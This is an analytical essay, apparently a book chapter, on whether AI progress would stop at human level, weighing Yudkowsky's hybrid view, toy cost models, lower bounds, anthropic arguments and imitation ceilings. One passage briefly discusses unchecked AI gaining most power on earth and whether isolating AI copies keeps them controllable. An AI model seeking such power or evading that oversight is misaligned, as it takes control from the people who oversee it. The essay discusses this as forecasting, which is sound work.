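The most useful part of the exchange for the hybrid position is a pair of scenarios about computing power. In the first, human programmers are much worse than evolution was at building intelligence, and even a crude AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. Human-level AI is then very hard to reach. But an AI that got there and learned to run as efficiently as a brain would need only 1 percent of its hardware to think as well as before, and could use the other 99 percent to think better. In the second, the programmers are better than evolution and get human-level AI from a tenth of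 a brain's computing power. Human-level AI is then easier to reach, but the AI has no spare hardware to use for better thinking. It might stay at human level for years, through two or three more doublings of computing power, though Yudkowsky's upper limit was ten years.

In this model, the harder human level is to reach, the less time AI spends there, which is nearly the opposite of what most people would guess. This result assumes that the difficulty comes from wasted computing power that someone later recovers. If intelligence really does require a hundred brains' worth of chips, the other 99 percent isn't waste and can't be recovered.

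By 2002 Yudkowsky no longer allowed for a ten-year wait. His chapter from that year contains one reply to his own scenario. In 1998 he had assumed that the AI's computing power was more or less fixed in the short run, but he now observed that a project with an impressive result could attract funding and buy hundreds of times as much hardware. At one doubling every eighteen months, a hundredfold increase takes ten years, so a project that could buy it would skip the wait. This reply works if the first human-level AI runs on little hardware. If the AI already occupied a tenth of the world's computers, roughly as in Yudkowsky's scenario with the inefficient programmers, no project could buy a hundred times more.

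### Two questions, four positions

Whether general cognition is hard to build and whether progress ends at human level are separate yes-or-no questions, so there are four combinations of answers.

| | Progress ends at human level | Progress continues past human level |
|---|---|---|
| General cognition is hard to build | Someone who thinks that the brain is about as good as minds get, and that engineers will need generations to match it | Yudkowsky in 2002 (the hybrid position) |
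| General cognition is easy to build | Someone who thinks that training on human work brings AI up to human level cheaply and then holds it there | Vinge, who in 1993 expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years |

It isn't clear which row of the right-hand column More belongs in, because he was confident that human-level AI would come but didn't say how much work it would take. The table shows only whether progress continues past human level, but he cared most about how long that would take.

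"Hard" and "easy" are relative. Many AI researchers of the time would have thought Vinge's thirty-year forecast wildly optimistic, and no one who expected to spend a career on the problem would have called it easy.

### Three ways to spend sixty years

To see that the hybrid position is consistent, consider three cases with made-up numbers. In each, AI develops in ten steps, and each step is an equal gain in ability on some agreed scale. AI enters the human range when it completes step 6 and surpasses the best humans when it completes step 7. Reaching step 6 always takes 60 years, and the cases differ only in how the work is distributed.

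| | Steps 1 to 5 | Step 6 | Total to reach humans | Step 7 | Steps 7 to 10 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: every step costs the same | 10 years each | 10 years | 60 years | 10 years | 40 years |
| Case B: one step is very expensive | 2 years each | 50 years | 60 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| Case C: each step costs double the last | about 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15 years | 30 years | 60 years | 61 years | 914 years |

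The figures in case C come from a geometric series. If the first step takes $c$ years, then the first six take $c(1+2+4+8+16+32) = 63c$. Setting this equal to 60 gives $c \approx 0.95$, and step 7 takes $64c$, or about 61 years.

In all three cases, human level is hard to reach, because it takes 60 years, and it is not an end point, because steps 7 to 10 follow. The two halves of the hybrid position are therefore consistent. But someone who knew only that human level had taken 60 years couldn't tell whether the next step would take 2 years or 61, or whether it was possible at all. A case in which step 7 is impossible could have the same first 60 years. The difficulty of reaching human level therefore doesn't show whether AI will stop there.

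Yudkowsky's account of why AI is hard suggests something like case B, though this is a reconstruction and he gives no schedule. If a mind needs many parts that only work together, developers could work for decades with little to show, then make rapid progress once all the parts were in place. He expected the parts to come together in a primitive form, well below human level, so the slow step would be perhaps the third rather than the sixth. The total would not change, and AI would still take 60 years to reach human level and 2 years to move well past it.

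More's view fits a schedule in which the expensive step is the seventh. It also fits case C.

### If every gain costs more than the last

Case C is the basis for the main objection to the hybrid position. The objector accepts that general cognition is hard but suggests that there may be no single obstacle, and that each gain in ability may take more work than the one before. This would not be surprising, since researchers tend to make the easy improvements first. In that case, the difficulty would not end at human level, and AI could remain near that level for as long as it took to get there.

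The doubling in case C isn't essential. If each step costs $r$ times the last, then after $n$ steps the next one takes

$$\frac{r^n(r-1)}{r^n-1}$$

times as long as all the earlier ones combined. With six steps behind us and 60 years gone, step 7 takes about 14 years if costs rise by 10 percent per step, 33 years if they rise by half, and 61 if they double. If they rise tenfold, it takes 540 years.

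A long stay of this kind would not be a coincidence and needs no common cause, because nothing in case C is specific to human level. Each step takes twice as long as the one before. If AI had reached only step 4 after 60 years, step 5 would take 64 years, and if it had reached step 8, step 9 would take about 60. Whatever step AI has reached, the next will take about as long as all the earlier ones combined. The coincidence argument does not count against such a stay, because it concerns only permanent stops.

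A defender of the hybrid position can reply that case C describes slow progress, not a plateau. Step 7 does end, AI is above the human range after 61 years, and nothing about humans has turned out to be special. This reply is correct as a defense of the hybrid position.

The hybrid position abandons Yudkowsky's stronger claim, because it accepts that AI spends an extended period in the human range. It also gives up most of what made the argument urgent, since someone deciding today how to train doctors or write laws would do much the same whether AI stayed at human level for 61 years or permanently. The difference between slow progress and a plateau also becomes a matter of degree. A step that takes 61 years is slow progress, but one that takes 540 years is hard to distinguish from a plateau, especially with no guarantee that anyone will keep paying for the research that long.

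Yudkowsky provides one piece of evidence against case C, although he doesn't use it that way. He notes that developments in the human line came at an accelerating pace, with each adaptation for intelligence or language opening up new possibilities and adding to the pressure for more. If each gain in intelligence had been twice as hard for evolution as the last, we would expect progress to have slowed as human ancestors approached us. But Yudkowsky himself warns against assuming that evolution's limits apply to programmers, and it would be inconsistent to set those limits aside while assuming that the acceleration carries over.

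The table also measures difficulty in years, which depend on how much effort developers make. Suppose each step takes twice as much work as the last, as in case C, but developers also double their yearly effort every ten years by hiring people and buying chips. If the first step takes ten years, then so does every other step, and the history of the field looks exactly like case A. Now suppose that effort stops growing in year 60. Step 7 then takes about 14 years and step 8 about 29, because rising investment had been concealing the growth in work. Inferring from steady progress that the next step will take no longer therefore assumes that investment will keep rising, or that AI will take over enough of the research to make up the difference.

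The best evidence would be how long AI took to cross the human range in areas where it already has, such as chess, since thinking harder about the 60 years can't settle the matter.

### Two later versions of the position

The chapter predates the AI systems that people now argue about. Two writers have taken up the same combination of views since large language models appeared, and both expect something like case B.

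Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI to do what its developers intend), argued in 2023 that general intelligence is a threshold that a system either crosses or doesn't. He compared it to Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete system can perform any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory, and a system that falls just short of Turing-completeness cannot. Ruthenis used "general intelligence" to mean the ability to form new concepts for an unfamiliar situation and make plans with them, without learning each concept by trial and error. In his view, humans are the only animals that can do this.

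On this view, human level is related to the threshold for general intelligence because humans are the first species to have crossed it, but the threshold marks only where general intelligence starts. Ruthenis said people fall short of superintelligence because they have only so much computing power in their heads and can't freely rewrite their own instincts, and he saw no reason for AI to stall under exactly the same restrictions. He also expected AI to go further because companies were already training language models with enormous resources, even though he thought these models lacked general intelligence. If a developer found the missing piece and added it to a system of that size, the first true AGI would begin with far more resources than it needed to match a human.

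A commenter asked Ruthenis why a sharp jump at the threshold, if there is one, shouldn't end at or below human level, with ordinary progress from then on. Current models can't acquire their own chips or edit their own workings, the commenter argued, so a newly general AI would be under restrictions much like ours. Ruthenis answered that training would keep strengthening the general part of the system, and that developers wouldn't notice in time to stop, because a weak AGI is hard to tell from a very capable system that isn't one. He allowed that AI might stall slightly above human ability and thought that this would be dangerous enough. His version therefore rules out very little about where AI ends up, since it claims only that nothing holds AI at exactly human level.

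Other readers rejected the threshold itself. One thought it strange to give GPT-4, the leading language model of the time, a score of zero for general intelligence. Another expected better tests to show a modest amount of flexible reasoning in such models, and expected that reasoning to improve gradually. If they are right, there is no sudden jump, which was the reason to prefer case B to case A. The evidence has also changed since 2023. Ruthenis cited the absence of scientific breakthroughs as a sign that language models only recombine what people already know, and that argument is harder to make after the mathematics of 2026. He had anticipated this objection, arguing that a model familiar with every field could combine distant ideas without any real originality, but he admitted that he didn't know how to test for the difference.

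Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains learn in order to predict how advanced AI will work, defended a similar view in 2025. He doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence and expects a new paradigm, a different basic design, to do it. Once the new design does impressive things that language models can't, he expects it to need little further research and development to become superintelligent. He makes no such claim about the whole path from nothing to superintelligence, so his view allows the first six of the ten steps to take any length of time.

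Part of Byrnes's reason is that the new design would not learn by imitation. Training a language model on a sentence in a certain context makes it more likely to produce that sentence in that context. But a smart person who hears Bob say something odd doesn't start saying it herself, and may well ask Bob what he means. Byrnes thinks a module that made her repeat Bob would interfere with her understanding. If a system doesn't copy people, there is no obvious reason for its abilities to pause at their level.

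His critic in the discussion doubted that imitation is so useless. People learn a good deal from each other's examples, and a new design could presumably learn something from the same human data, so it would pass through the human range more gradually. The critic also thought that the brain's way of learning is probably much more complex than a language model's, so a stripped-down version of it would perform much worse. Researchers would then have to get many pieces right, which would leave more time between the first impressive results and the last.

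Byrnes compared language models to the older Go programs, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and its successors. He called the comparison imperfect. The critic pointed out that the older Go programs were respectable players, so if the comparison holds, language models would be able to automate a substantial part of human work before anything replaced them. Byrnes himself says that language models are already in the human range in many respects. Even if he is right that the last stretch will be short, AI could spend years at roughly human level while researchers look for the design that gets past it.

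## The case that brains are already near a limit on intelligence

The coincidence argument and the hybrid position both assume that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. If it can go only a little beyond, AI stopping at human level would not be strange, even without a common cause. Hardly anyone claims that humans are the best possible thinkers, but several writers have argued that the usual evidence that far better minds are possible is weak, or that such minds would gain little from being better.

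### Language as a single gain

People often argue that intelligence could go far beyond the human level because the gap between humans and other animals is so large. Humans write software and fly to the moon, while chimpanzees, our close relatives, do neither. If a fairly small difference between brains has such large effects, then intelligence presumably comes in a very wide range, and it would be surprising if humans happened to be at the top.

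*How Smart Are Humans?*, an online essay, questions whether the gap between humans and other primates is mainly one of intelligence. Only humans have complex language, which lets them exchange ideas and build up knowledge over generations. The essay argues that this would probably give humans a very large advantage even if they were otherwise no smarter than other primates. It hypothesizes that humans have an inborn ability to use complex language, as the linguist Noam Chomsky believes, and are otherwise only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, perhaps 1.5 times (an illustrative figure).

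Acquiring language may be a gain that a species can make only once, just as a country can greatly enlarge its workforce only once by allowing women to take jobs. If so, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is poor evidence that a similar gap lies above humans. The author predicts "AI geniuses, but not AI gods", meaning AI that is quite a bit more intelligent than people but not incomprehensible to them. The author calls this free speculation and gives it only some weight. Even if it is right, AI still ends up above the human range.

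Research on culture supports part of the hypothesis. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations. In *What makes us smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) criticize the "myth of the heroic brain", the assumption that people owe their intelligence and creativity to the raw power or inborn algorithms of individual brains. *How Culture Makes Us Smarter* gives the example that nobody could design even a kayak from scratch.

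The online essay *Limits to Learning* makes the strongest claim, that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none". It argues that evolution has programmed humans to imitate each other incessantly, and that people copy almost every clever thing they do, including counting. Generations of Romans had brains as good as ours, yet they did arithmetic with clumsy numerals and none of them came up with the system we use now.

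The Roman example shows how much a person's abilities depend on what others have already worked out, but it doesn't show that a chimpanzee could do as well with the same teaching. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* pointed out that most people can learn many things that nobody has managed to teach an animal, and that human intelligence shows in this capacity to learn. The author replied that animals have no motivation to study mathematics, so nobody knows what they could do if they tried, and that chimpanzees have better short-term memory than people. This reply leaves the question open, which is all the author needs, but it is far from showing that chimpanzees are nearly as smart as we are.

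The most direct test would be to measure how intelligent humans are without language. The author mentions children who grew up among animals, but commenters replied that these stories are badly documented. A better-known case is Genie, a girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation and never fully acquired a first language. When she was 14, researchers estimated her mental age at between five and eight. But she had also suffered severe abuse, so the author concedes that little follows from her case. The argument doesn't depend on it, because it requires only that language is a great advantage in itself. The author wouldn't be surprised if orangutans with language, and no other improvement, eventually outcompeted humans without it.

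One commenter replied that if humans owe their success to passing on knowledge, AI should have a much *larger* advantage over humans, because it can pass on knowledge far better. Unusually accomplished teachers often fail to bring a student up to their own level, whereas copying an AI loses nothing. Two AIs might also merge, combining what they know without the misunderstandings that come with putting thoughts into words.

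Copying produces more minds of the same quality, so it doesn't show that higher intelligence is possible. Merging might, because a merged mind could have an idea that depends on knowing two fields at once, but the commenter admitted that merging isn't automatic and gave no method for it. The reply is a stronger objection to the claim that the gain from language can't be repeated, because writing and printing brought further large gains of the same kind, and human language may be a crude early version of what machines could use.

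The author agreed that AI would benefit from copying, higher speed and the ability to restore earlier versions of itself, and said that unchecked AI systems would end up with most of the power on earth in every plausible scenario. The author and the commenter still disagreed about control. The author argued that if AI's advantage comes from numbers, developers could keep the copies from interacting and still get useful work out of them, which they couldn't do with a single vast mind. The commenter thought that a group of AIs far smarter than any group of humans would be about as hard to oversee as one brilliant AI.

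### Computational lower bounds

In the comments on the same essay, its author gave a second argument for small headroom. Learning from data and planning are both computations, and every computation has a *lower bound*, a minimum amount of resources that any method must use. If the brain's methods are already close to that minimum, redesigning them can't get much more thinking out of the same resources.

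A method is *Pareto-optimal* if no other method improves on it in one respect, such as time, without doing worse in another, such as memory or the amount of data it needs. The author suggested that the brain may be Pareto-optimal for most important cognitive tasks, or within a "small-ish polynomial factor" of optimal.

The author's example of a task with a high minimum cost is satisfiability. Someone has a list of conditions on some variables, each of which can be true or false, and wants to find a setting of the variables that meets every condition. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ settings, so a computer that tries them all does twice as much work for each variable added. Suppose it can handle 50 variables in a day. A computer a million times as fast can handle

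$$50 + \log_2(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 70$$

which is only 20 more. Better methods exist than trying everything, but nobody has found one that avoids this kind of growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. If planning were like this, an AI with a million times the computing power of a person could plan 70 yes-or-no decisions ahead where the person could plan 50.

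This is the strongest form of small headroom, because it would hold however much hardware improved. But not every task needs so much computation. If the computation a task needs grows with the square of its size, a million times more computing power handles a problem a thousand times as large. Worst cases can also be misleading. Engineers routinely use satisfiability programs on problems with many thousands of variables, which works because practical problems tend to have structure that a clever program can exploit. Finding that structure is a large part of what people mean by intelligence, and the worst-case bound doesn't limit it.

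"Within a polynomial factor" also leaves more room for improvement than it seems to. Suppose the brain takes $n^2$ steps to do a task that the best possible method does in $n$. The brain is then within a factor of $n$, one of the smallest polynomial factors, but on a problem of size one million it still takes a million times as many steps as the best method.

Another commenter argued that brains are unlikely to be near the optimum for science and programming, because these tasks are so new that evolution has had no time to adapt brains to them. The commenter thought even the best people do them abysmally, and gave an example from AI research. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a very simple rule for an artificial neuron. If the input is positive, the neuron passes it on, and otherwise it outputs zero. By the commenter's account, a paper in *Nature* explained the advantages of ReLUs in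 2000, the field ignored this for about a decade, and ReLUs became dominant only around 2015. An AI that tested all the good ideas in neglected papers could improve quickly without any new ideas of its own.

The author asked what human performance was supposed to be abysmal compared to. It is poor compared to a mind that draws every conclusion its data supports, but no such mind can exist. For example, finding the shortest program that reproduces a given set of data is uncomputable in general. Any reasoner has to skim most of what it sees and guess which parts deserve attention, so even the best possible AI would often miss things that look obvious in hindsight. The ReLU story therefore can't show how far humans are from the optimum. But these limits don't make it reasonable to overlook a useful one-line formula for fifteen years. Most of the boost in the commenter's example comes from reading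 and testing more papers than any human could, which is more of the same work rather than a higher kind of intelligence.

Even if the brain's methods were close to optimal, the author expected AI to end up with vastly more "cognitive force" than humans, because it could run faster and have more memory and data. But AI couldn't become enormously smarter on a fixed set of chips by rewriting its own code. Its growth would depend on resources that people could control, and might look like a sudden rise in economic growth rather than the arrival of something godlike. So the argument from lower bounds, even at its strongest, is mainly a reason to doubt that AI will rapidly surpass humans, and only a weak reason to expect it to stop at human level.

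### Universality

Some people believe that humans have already made the last big jump in intelligence. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any computer program step by step, so in principle she can compute whatever a computer can. If an idea is too large to hold in her head, she can write parts of it down. On this view, a motivated person with good notes and unlimited time could grasp anything that any mind could. So an AI might be faster and have a better memory, but it could never be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees.

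Carrying out a computation takes much less than understanding it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did about 350 billion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word that it produced. Someone who did one of these operations every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need more than 100,000 years to work out one word, and might still have no idea why it was that word. Even an ant's brain might be universal, in the sense of being able to carry out any computation, if it had enough external memory and someone to arrange its inputs. But nobody thinks that ants can understand everything.

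Defenders of universality therefore need a stronger notion of it, based on an ability to grasp things that people have and ants lack. But then it is unclear which people are universal. Many adults could study physics forever, with a laptop and without aging, and never discover quantum mechanics. If they lack universality, a sharp line divides the human population, which is hard to believe. If universality comes in degrees, an AI might have more of it than the smartest human.

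The fact that nobody has found an idea that makes sense but that humans can't understand is little evidence that no such ideas exist, because a person would have to understand an idea fairly well to recognize that it made sense. Chimpanzees presumably can't recognize that calculus makes sense, for the same reason.

Universality also makes it harder to argue that headroom is small, because it implies that speed can substitute for quality. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed would ever arrive at a human insight, but if humans are universal, they don't have the dog's limitation. One commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* imagined a genius running at 10,000 times normal speed on 10,000 times as many processors. If the processors run separate copies, they do a hundred million years of a genius's thinking in a year. A problem that one mind must solve in sequence would get only ten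 thousand years of thinking, which is still longer than the history of writing. This is all more of the same intelligence, but if universality is true, more of the same can eventually solve any problem. A machine that solves in a year what would take humans ten thousand years is far above the human range by any practical test.

### Where natural selection stopped

Natural selection made human ancestors smarter over millions of years, but this trend seems to have slowed or stopped. One explanation is diminishing returns. Bigger brains use more energy and make childbirth more dangerous, and at some point these drawbacks may have outweighed the benefits of further intelligence.

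This would show that brains are near some limit, but as Yudkowsky noted, the limit may apply only to natural selection working on neurons. Diminishing returns would be evidence about machines only if they came from the increasing difficulty of thinking itself, as they would with the computational lower bounds. Nothing in the human record separates that difficulty from the problems caused by large heads.

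Miles's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (Philosophy Now, 2024) gives a different explanation. It starts from the biologist John Maynard Smith's list of eight major transitions in evolution, the last of which is high intelligence through language. Miles thinks evolved intelligence has two ceilings. The first exists because smarter primates are better at cheating each other, which makes large groups unstable, so chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred and never get very smart. Humans broke through this ceiling when their brains became complex enough to share concepts. Culture rather than kinship then held their groups together, and the groups grew into cities and nations. The second ceiling exists because, according to Miles, natural selection no longer acted on human behavior from then on, so it could not make people any smarter. He concludes that evolution will never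 produce anyone smarter than us, on any planet.

Miles's claim that selection ceased entirely is a strong one, and he supports it mainly with this argument. Even if he is right, his title is misleading when applied to AI, because his ceiling applies to evolved minds. His argument actually supports the view that minds can be more intelligent than ours. If human intelligence stopped rising because selection stopped acting on it, the cause was unrelated to how intelligent a mind can be.

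A common reply to the idea that brains are near a limit rests on a similar thought. *How good are humans at mathematics?* (2023), which argues that humans are "incredibly stupid", imagines a planet where animals evolve to hunt and to impress mates. As a side effect, some of them come closer to being able to build a technological civilization. Ants cooperate in large groups but aren't smart enough, and elephants are smart but haven't built one either. Intelligence evolves in small, slow steps, while a civilization develops much faster. The first species able to build one will therefore do so while it is still barely able to, before it has had time to get much smarter.

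Unlike the arguments from copying and speed, this reply concerns the quality of minds. It gives a reason to think human intelligence is nowhere near optimal, since nothing ever selected for the optimum. But it places humans near the *minimum* needed for civilization, and it doesn't establish how far away the maximum is. If language accounts for most of what made civilization possible, and there is little to gain beyond it, humans could be both barely able to build a civilization and close to the top. Ruling this out takes separate evidence that better minds are possible, and the variation among people provides some. Some people are far better at mathematics than others, although everyone's brain weighs about three pounds and runs on about 20 watts. It would be odd if the most gifted person so far had also reached the limit for machines that can use a million times the power.

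### Limited returns to intelligence

Even if much better minds are possible, they might not accomplish much more than good ones. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the best way to predict it is to say "heads" every time. A child can do that, and no superintelligence that sees only past results will be right more than 60 percent of the time in the long run. When chance decides most of an outcome, even much greater intelligence can improve performance only a little.

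Experiments may impose a similar limit. A commenter on *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, an online post from April 2026, reported that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has spoken of "diminishing returns to intelligence". In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Amodei said that economists study the marginal productivity of land and labor but have never thought about that of intelligence. He thought the ceiling was extremely high in chess and Go. But in biology, researchers have to try things in the world and get medicines through a regulatory system, and he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective there than 100 million geniuses.

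A made-up example shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, two for thinking and eight for trials. An infinitely fast thinker would still need eight years, saving only 20 percent. But suppose also that nine out of ten drugs fail, so researchers typically have to try ten, one after another, to find one that works. That takes a hundred years. Someone who could pick the right drug at the start, and do the thinking in no time, would finish in eight. How much intelligence helps depends on whether existing data contains clues to which drug will work.

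Commenters on the post disagreed about this. One suggested that because the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, experiments are in principle mostly a way to save computation. Others replied that the laws don't specify the starting point, and that nobody could say anything useful about dogs from physics alone without knowing what a dog is. The first commenter agreed that an AI would still have to collect data, but said we shouldn't assume it would need as much as humans do. That seems right, and it is an argument for higher intelligence rather than for more workers, because it is about drawing better conclusions from the same evidence. But nobody in the discussion could say how many fewer experiments a better mind would need, and Amodei's view depends on that number.

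*Limits to Learning* makes the case for data more formally, using scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the performance of language models. A common form is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the model's error at predicting text, $N$ is its size, $D$ is the amount of text it learned from, and the other letters are positive constants. The essay's author treats size as the amount of thinking and data as the amount of observing. If the model grows forever while the data stays the same, the middle term shrinks to nothing, but the error never falls below $E + B/D^{\beta}$. The first part of that remainder is the unpredictability of the text itself, like the coin's, and only more data can reduce the second.

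The author uses this to explain why AI could surpass humans so quickly at Go. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without human games, took only days to surpass what people had learned over centuries, because it could generate unlimited data by playing against itself. Data about the real world is much harder to get. The author then asks whether readers would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years, and expects many to choose the papers.

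Choosing the papers would be sensible, but someone would first have to do the research in them. If a population of people with IQs of 200 could do those fifty years of research in ten, the value of the papers is a measure of the value of intelligence. The formula also doesn't imply that the limit is near human intelligence. Language models have already read far more than any person could, and many AI systems could run many experiments at once. The author accepts that a machine could be more intelligent than a human and objects mainly to the idea that it could do something unprecedented, such as taking over the world, on its first attempt.

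Amodei doesn't defend a human-level plateau either. The post's author claimed that Amodei doesn't believe in superintelligence in a strong sense, which includes getting around what look like fundamental bottlenecks to achieve seemingly magical results very quickly. Several readers objected that Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would be far smarter than any human. One of them quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts very fast minds and large collectives as forms of superintelligence. In the same interview, Amodei allowed that an AI that didn't have to care about humans might go to Mars and build its own society of automated factories. So the limit he describes is largely on how fast AI can improve human society in a way that people would accept, and AI's own abilities could keep growing while its effects on society lagged behind.

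### The anthropic argument

*An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) uses anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as a particular kind of observer. It uses no facts about brains or computers. If 95 percent of people have one variant of a gene and you have no other information, you should think you probably have that variant. If you know only which variant you have, you should think it is probably the common one. Pereira applies this reasoning to minds. If the future holds vast numbers of superintelligent minds, then having a human mind is very unusual.

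He relies on an extension of Bostrom's *self-sampling assumption*, according to which one should reason as if one were a random sample from all observers of the relevant kind. Taken literally, this gives the wrong answer even for the present, because animals vastly outnumber people and a random conscious observer would almost certainly not be human. Pereira therefore weights each moment of experience by the amount of consciousness it contains, so that a human moment counts for more than a mouse's. The argument is then:

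1. If people create one AI that dwarfs human intelligence as humans dwarf a mouse, many such AIs will exist.
2. If many exist, most of the consciousness there ever is will be theirs.
3. By the weighted assumption, humans are fairly typical, so most consciousness is probably not in such AIs.
4. So people will probably not create one.

With made-up numbers, suppose that a forecaster is 90 percent confident that vast AI minds will come to dominate. If they do, human-like minds have 0.1 percent of all consciousness, and if they don't, 90 percent. Once she takes into account that she is human, her confidence in the vast minds becomes

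$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.01$$

or about 1 percent. No evidence about chips or neurons could easily compete with that.

Even if the reasoning is sound, it supports small headroom only indirectly. Pereira says that it identifies no obstacle to superintelligence and only suggests that there might be one, which could be our destroying ourselves first. It also lowers the chance of human-level AI, just as learning that a road is less than 100 miles long makes it less likely to be at least 10 miles long. And it applies only to conscious AI, because a superintelligence with no experiences wouldn't make humans atypical.

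The weighting is the weakest part of Pereira's argument. He introduces it so that humans come out as typical, but one could equally conclude that they are not and that the assumption is unreliable. Nobody knows how to measure an amount of consciousness, though he mentions $\Phi$, a quantity from one theory of consciousness, as a candidate.

Pereira borrows an example from the philosopher John Leslie to show that future observers can matter. In it, three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand receive them in a later one. Someone with an emerald who doesn't know the date should bet on the later century, since five thousand people would win and only three would lose. But in Leslie's example both groups are certain to exist, whereas whether the vast minds will exist is the question.

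Some philosophers would add a rule for that situation, the *self-indication assumption*. It holds that your existence favors theories with more observers, because more observers means more chances for you to be one. In the example above, suppose that the amount of human consciousness is the same in both futures. The future with the vast minds then contains 900 times as much consciousness in total, and a version of the rule weighted the same way as Pereira's would multiply its odds against the other future by 900. This exactly cancels the effect of being human, and the forecaster is back at 90 percent. Bostrom rejects the self-indication assumption because it would make people nearly certain, before they looked at any evidence, that the universe contains a huge number of observers. So the forecaster can arrive at 1 percent or 90 percent from the same facts, depending on which rule she finds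 less implausible.

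## The case that human data, judges and designers hold AI near human level

Today's leading AI systems depend heavily on people. They learn from text that people wrote, people grade many of their answers, and people design them. Any of these three could be a common cause that stops AI near human level, even if far better minds are possible. The three need separate treatment, because an AI that had learned all it could from human text might still depend on human graders.

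### Human designers

In an online discussion of whether AI would stop at human level, one commenter imagined Martians building AI. Their progress might slow as their machines approached Martian level, even though that level has no significance for anyone else. Likewise, human level might not be an arbitrary stopping point for human builders. The commenter didn't hold this view strongly and gave a probability of under 20 percent that the best AI would stay roughly comparable to humans for at least 50 years, but gave every other level a lower probability.

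If the Martian argument is right, the independence premise is false, but AI progress could still end well above or below the builders' own level. Suppose progress ends at $C = kh$, where $h$ is the ability of the best designers and $k$ is a fixed positive number. Smarter designers then get better AI whatever $k$ is. In the earlier toy model, the human range ran from 4 to 4.5, so with $h = 4.5$, AI stops inside that range only if $k$ is between about 0.89 and 1. If $k$ is 0.5, AI never matches its designers, and if $k$ is 3, it far exceeds them. The Martian argument gives no reason to expect $k$ to be close to 1.

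Deep Blue's programmers built a chess player that could beat all of them. This weakens the argument that AI will stay near human level because designers can't build a mind whose thinking they couldn't follow. The argument is even weaker for machine learning, where designers write the learning procedure and the system acquires abilities that they may not understand. A better reason to expect designers to limit AI is that they have to tell whether a change has improved the system, which could become difficult once it surpasses them. But this is a difficulty with judging AI's work rather than designing it. Also, if AI takes over the research, the designers will no longer be human.

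### The imitation ceiling

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it written by humans. If it learned to do this perfectly and then wrote by making the same predictions, its writing would look just like human writing, so it seems that its writing couldn't be any better. This is the argument for an imitation ceiling.

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, describes five ways an AI that imitates humans can outperform them. The simplest is by removing noise. People make different mistakes, so an AI that consistently gives the typical answer will do better than the typical person.

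Another is specialization. People tend to write about what they know, so an AI that predicts the likely answer will sound like a hydrologist when asked about water and like an entomologist when asked about bugs. No single person is an expert on everything. The AI loses this advantage when the people who write most about a subject know least about it, as with conspiracy theories.

A third is interpolation, or combining what different people know. Suppose Alice and Bob both know that soup, bread and coffee together cost $10. Alice also knows that the bread costs $3, and Bob knows that the coffee costs $2. Neither can work out the price of the soup alone, but an AI that has learned from both can work out that it is $5. Cunningham proves a result of this kind in a simple mathematical model.

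An AI may also have better priors, meaning assumptions about which patterns are likely. Trained on records of the night sky, it might find a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model doing this.

The last mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to explain. Someone may recognize a beautiful picture without being able to paint one. If an AI learns to predict such judgments, it can search for a picture that people will find beautiful.

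Some of these mechanisms take AI further than others. Cunningham distinguishes an AI that beats the best individual over a whole set of questions from one that beats the best person on each question. Noise and specialization are enough for the first. An AI that knows as much about water as a hydrologist and as much about bugs as an entomologist outperforms either of them overall, but it may know only things that some expert already knows. Beating the best person on each question requires one of the other three mechanisms, and on some tasks no AI could do it. For example, what a sentence means depends on what people take it to mean, so no AI can understand ordinary English better than the people who speak it.

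### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three experts answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

So the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time, although no single expert is right more than 70 percent of the time. With five experts the figure is about 84 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as more are added.

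If the experts always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time, however many vote. In an intermediate case, all the experts believe a myth on 20 percent of the questions, and each is independently right 87.5 percent of the time on the rest. Each is still right 70 percent of the time overall. A majority vote of three is right about 77 percent of the time, but even a million experts can't get above 80 percent, because they all get the same 20 percent of the questions wrong.

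*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on AI in a math competition, gives a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of extra votes. If $N$ votes have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight votes count as 2.6. As $N$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\rho$, so at this correlation no number of votes is worth more than about 3.3.

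AI systems share many of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote didn't always select it.

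Human writers also share errors, since they learn from the same teachers and books. Averaging their answers removes individual mistakes but not those shared by a whole civilization. Bloodletting had wide support in the medical writings of 1700, so if an AI were trained on them, taking the most common answer would only make it recommend bloodletting more consistently.

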